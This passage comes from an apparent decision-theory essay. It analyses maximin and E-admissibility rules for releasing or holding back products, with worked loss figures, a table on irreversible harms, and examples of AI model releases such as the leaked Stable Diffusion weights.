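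A regulator that follows E-admissibility is instead open to pressure, because the rule permits it to release or hold the product after either result. Its decision can therefore depend on who lobbied it last. This is Mahtani's instability on a larger scale, and an interest group can exploit it by proposing whichever value of *c* suits its case.

Losses can also build up without anyone trying to cause them. Suppose a regulator faces a hundred unrelated products like the one in the second case. If 15 of them are harmful, releasing all of them gains $850 million and costs $600 million, so the regulator gives up $250 million by holding them all back. If the firms had already booked their launches and the regulator made them all cancel, the firms would lose $40 million in total. The average result becomes predictable over many products, so repeatedly choosing the unanimously worse plan looks more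 like giving up a sure gain.

The regulator may never discover its mistake. A product kept off the market causes no harm and brings no benefit, so a regulator that holds every product back gets no evidence about how often harmful ones pass the pilot, and its range for *c* never narrows. *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States* reports that the EU approved no new genetically modified organism between 1998 and the adoption of the 2001 directive. We can't tell from such a record whether the caution was justified.

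### When a release cannot be undone

The calculation for a hundred products assumes that losses add up and that gains elsewhere can make up for them. A harm that ends the series, or that nobody can repair, does not average out this way. *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States* describes the precautionary principle behind the European rules as calling for action before dangerous and irreversible consequences occur, even if the science is inconclusive.

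Irreversibility matters in the second case because it affects the size of the loss. If the firm could recall a harmful product quickly, the loss might be much less than $40 million.

| Loss if the product is harmful | Value of release before the pilot | What maximin recommends after the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Below $28.3 million | positive | release after either result |
| From $28.3 million to $37.8 million | positive | release only after a clean pilot |
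| From $37.8 million to $56.7 million | positive | hold after either result |
| Above $56.7 million | negative | hold after either result |

Maximin leads to a plan that is worse under every function only in the third row. If the loss is small enough, the firm releases the product whatever the pilot finds, and if it is large enough, holding from the start is better under every function. This kind of inconsistency therefore disappears for the most extreme harms, provided that the firm still thinks 15% of such products are harmful.

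The firm may also be able to hold the product now and release it later. Suppose that waiting a year costs $1 million and will show for certain whether the product is harmful. Before the pilot, waiting is worth 0.85 × 10 − 1 = $7.5 million, three times as much as release. After either pilot result, waiting has a higher expected value than release on every function, and this would be true at any cost of waiting below about $1.7 million. A firm that holds the product back after an unclear pilot then makes no mistake. The objection to holding in the second case applies only if holding is permanent.

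The pilot itself may be impossible to undo. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, without yet publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI can withdraw access to Astra, which runs on its own servers, but it can't recall the copies of GPT-2 that people have downloaded.

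In the first case, a leak would turn the pilot into a full release. If ℓ is the probability of a leak before the results are in, the lowest expected value of running the pilot is

0.3(1 − ℓ) − 5ℓ = 0.3 − 5.3ℓ

A maximin firm should therefore run the pilot only if the chance of a leak is below about 5.7%. For someone who gives harm a probability of 0.05, a leak would lower the value of the pilot only from $7.55 million to $7.5 million.

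Holding back can also be irreversible. Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind its competitors may never regain its influence over how others build AI. In the second case, suppose the firm thinks that holding its product back will let a more careless rival take its place, at a cost of $1 million. Under maximin, the firm should then release after a clean pilot. If it puts the cost above $3.04 million, it should release even after an incident. Mowshowitz's worry about excuses applies to this figure, because the firm makes the estimate itself and benefits from a high one. A regulator that can hold back all the competitors together doesn't have to include this cost.
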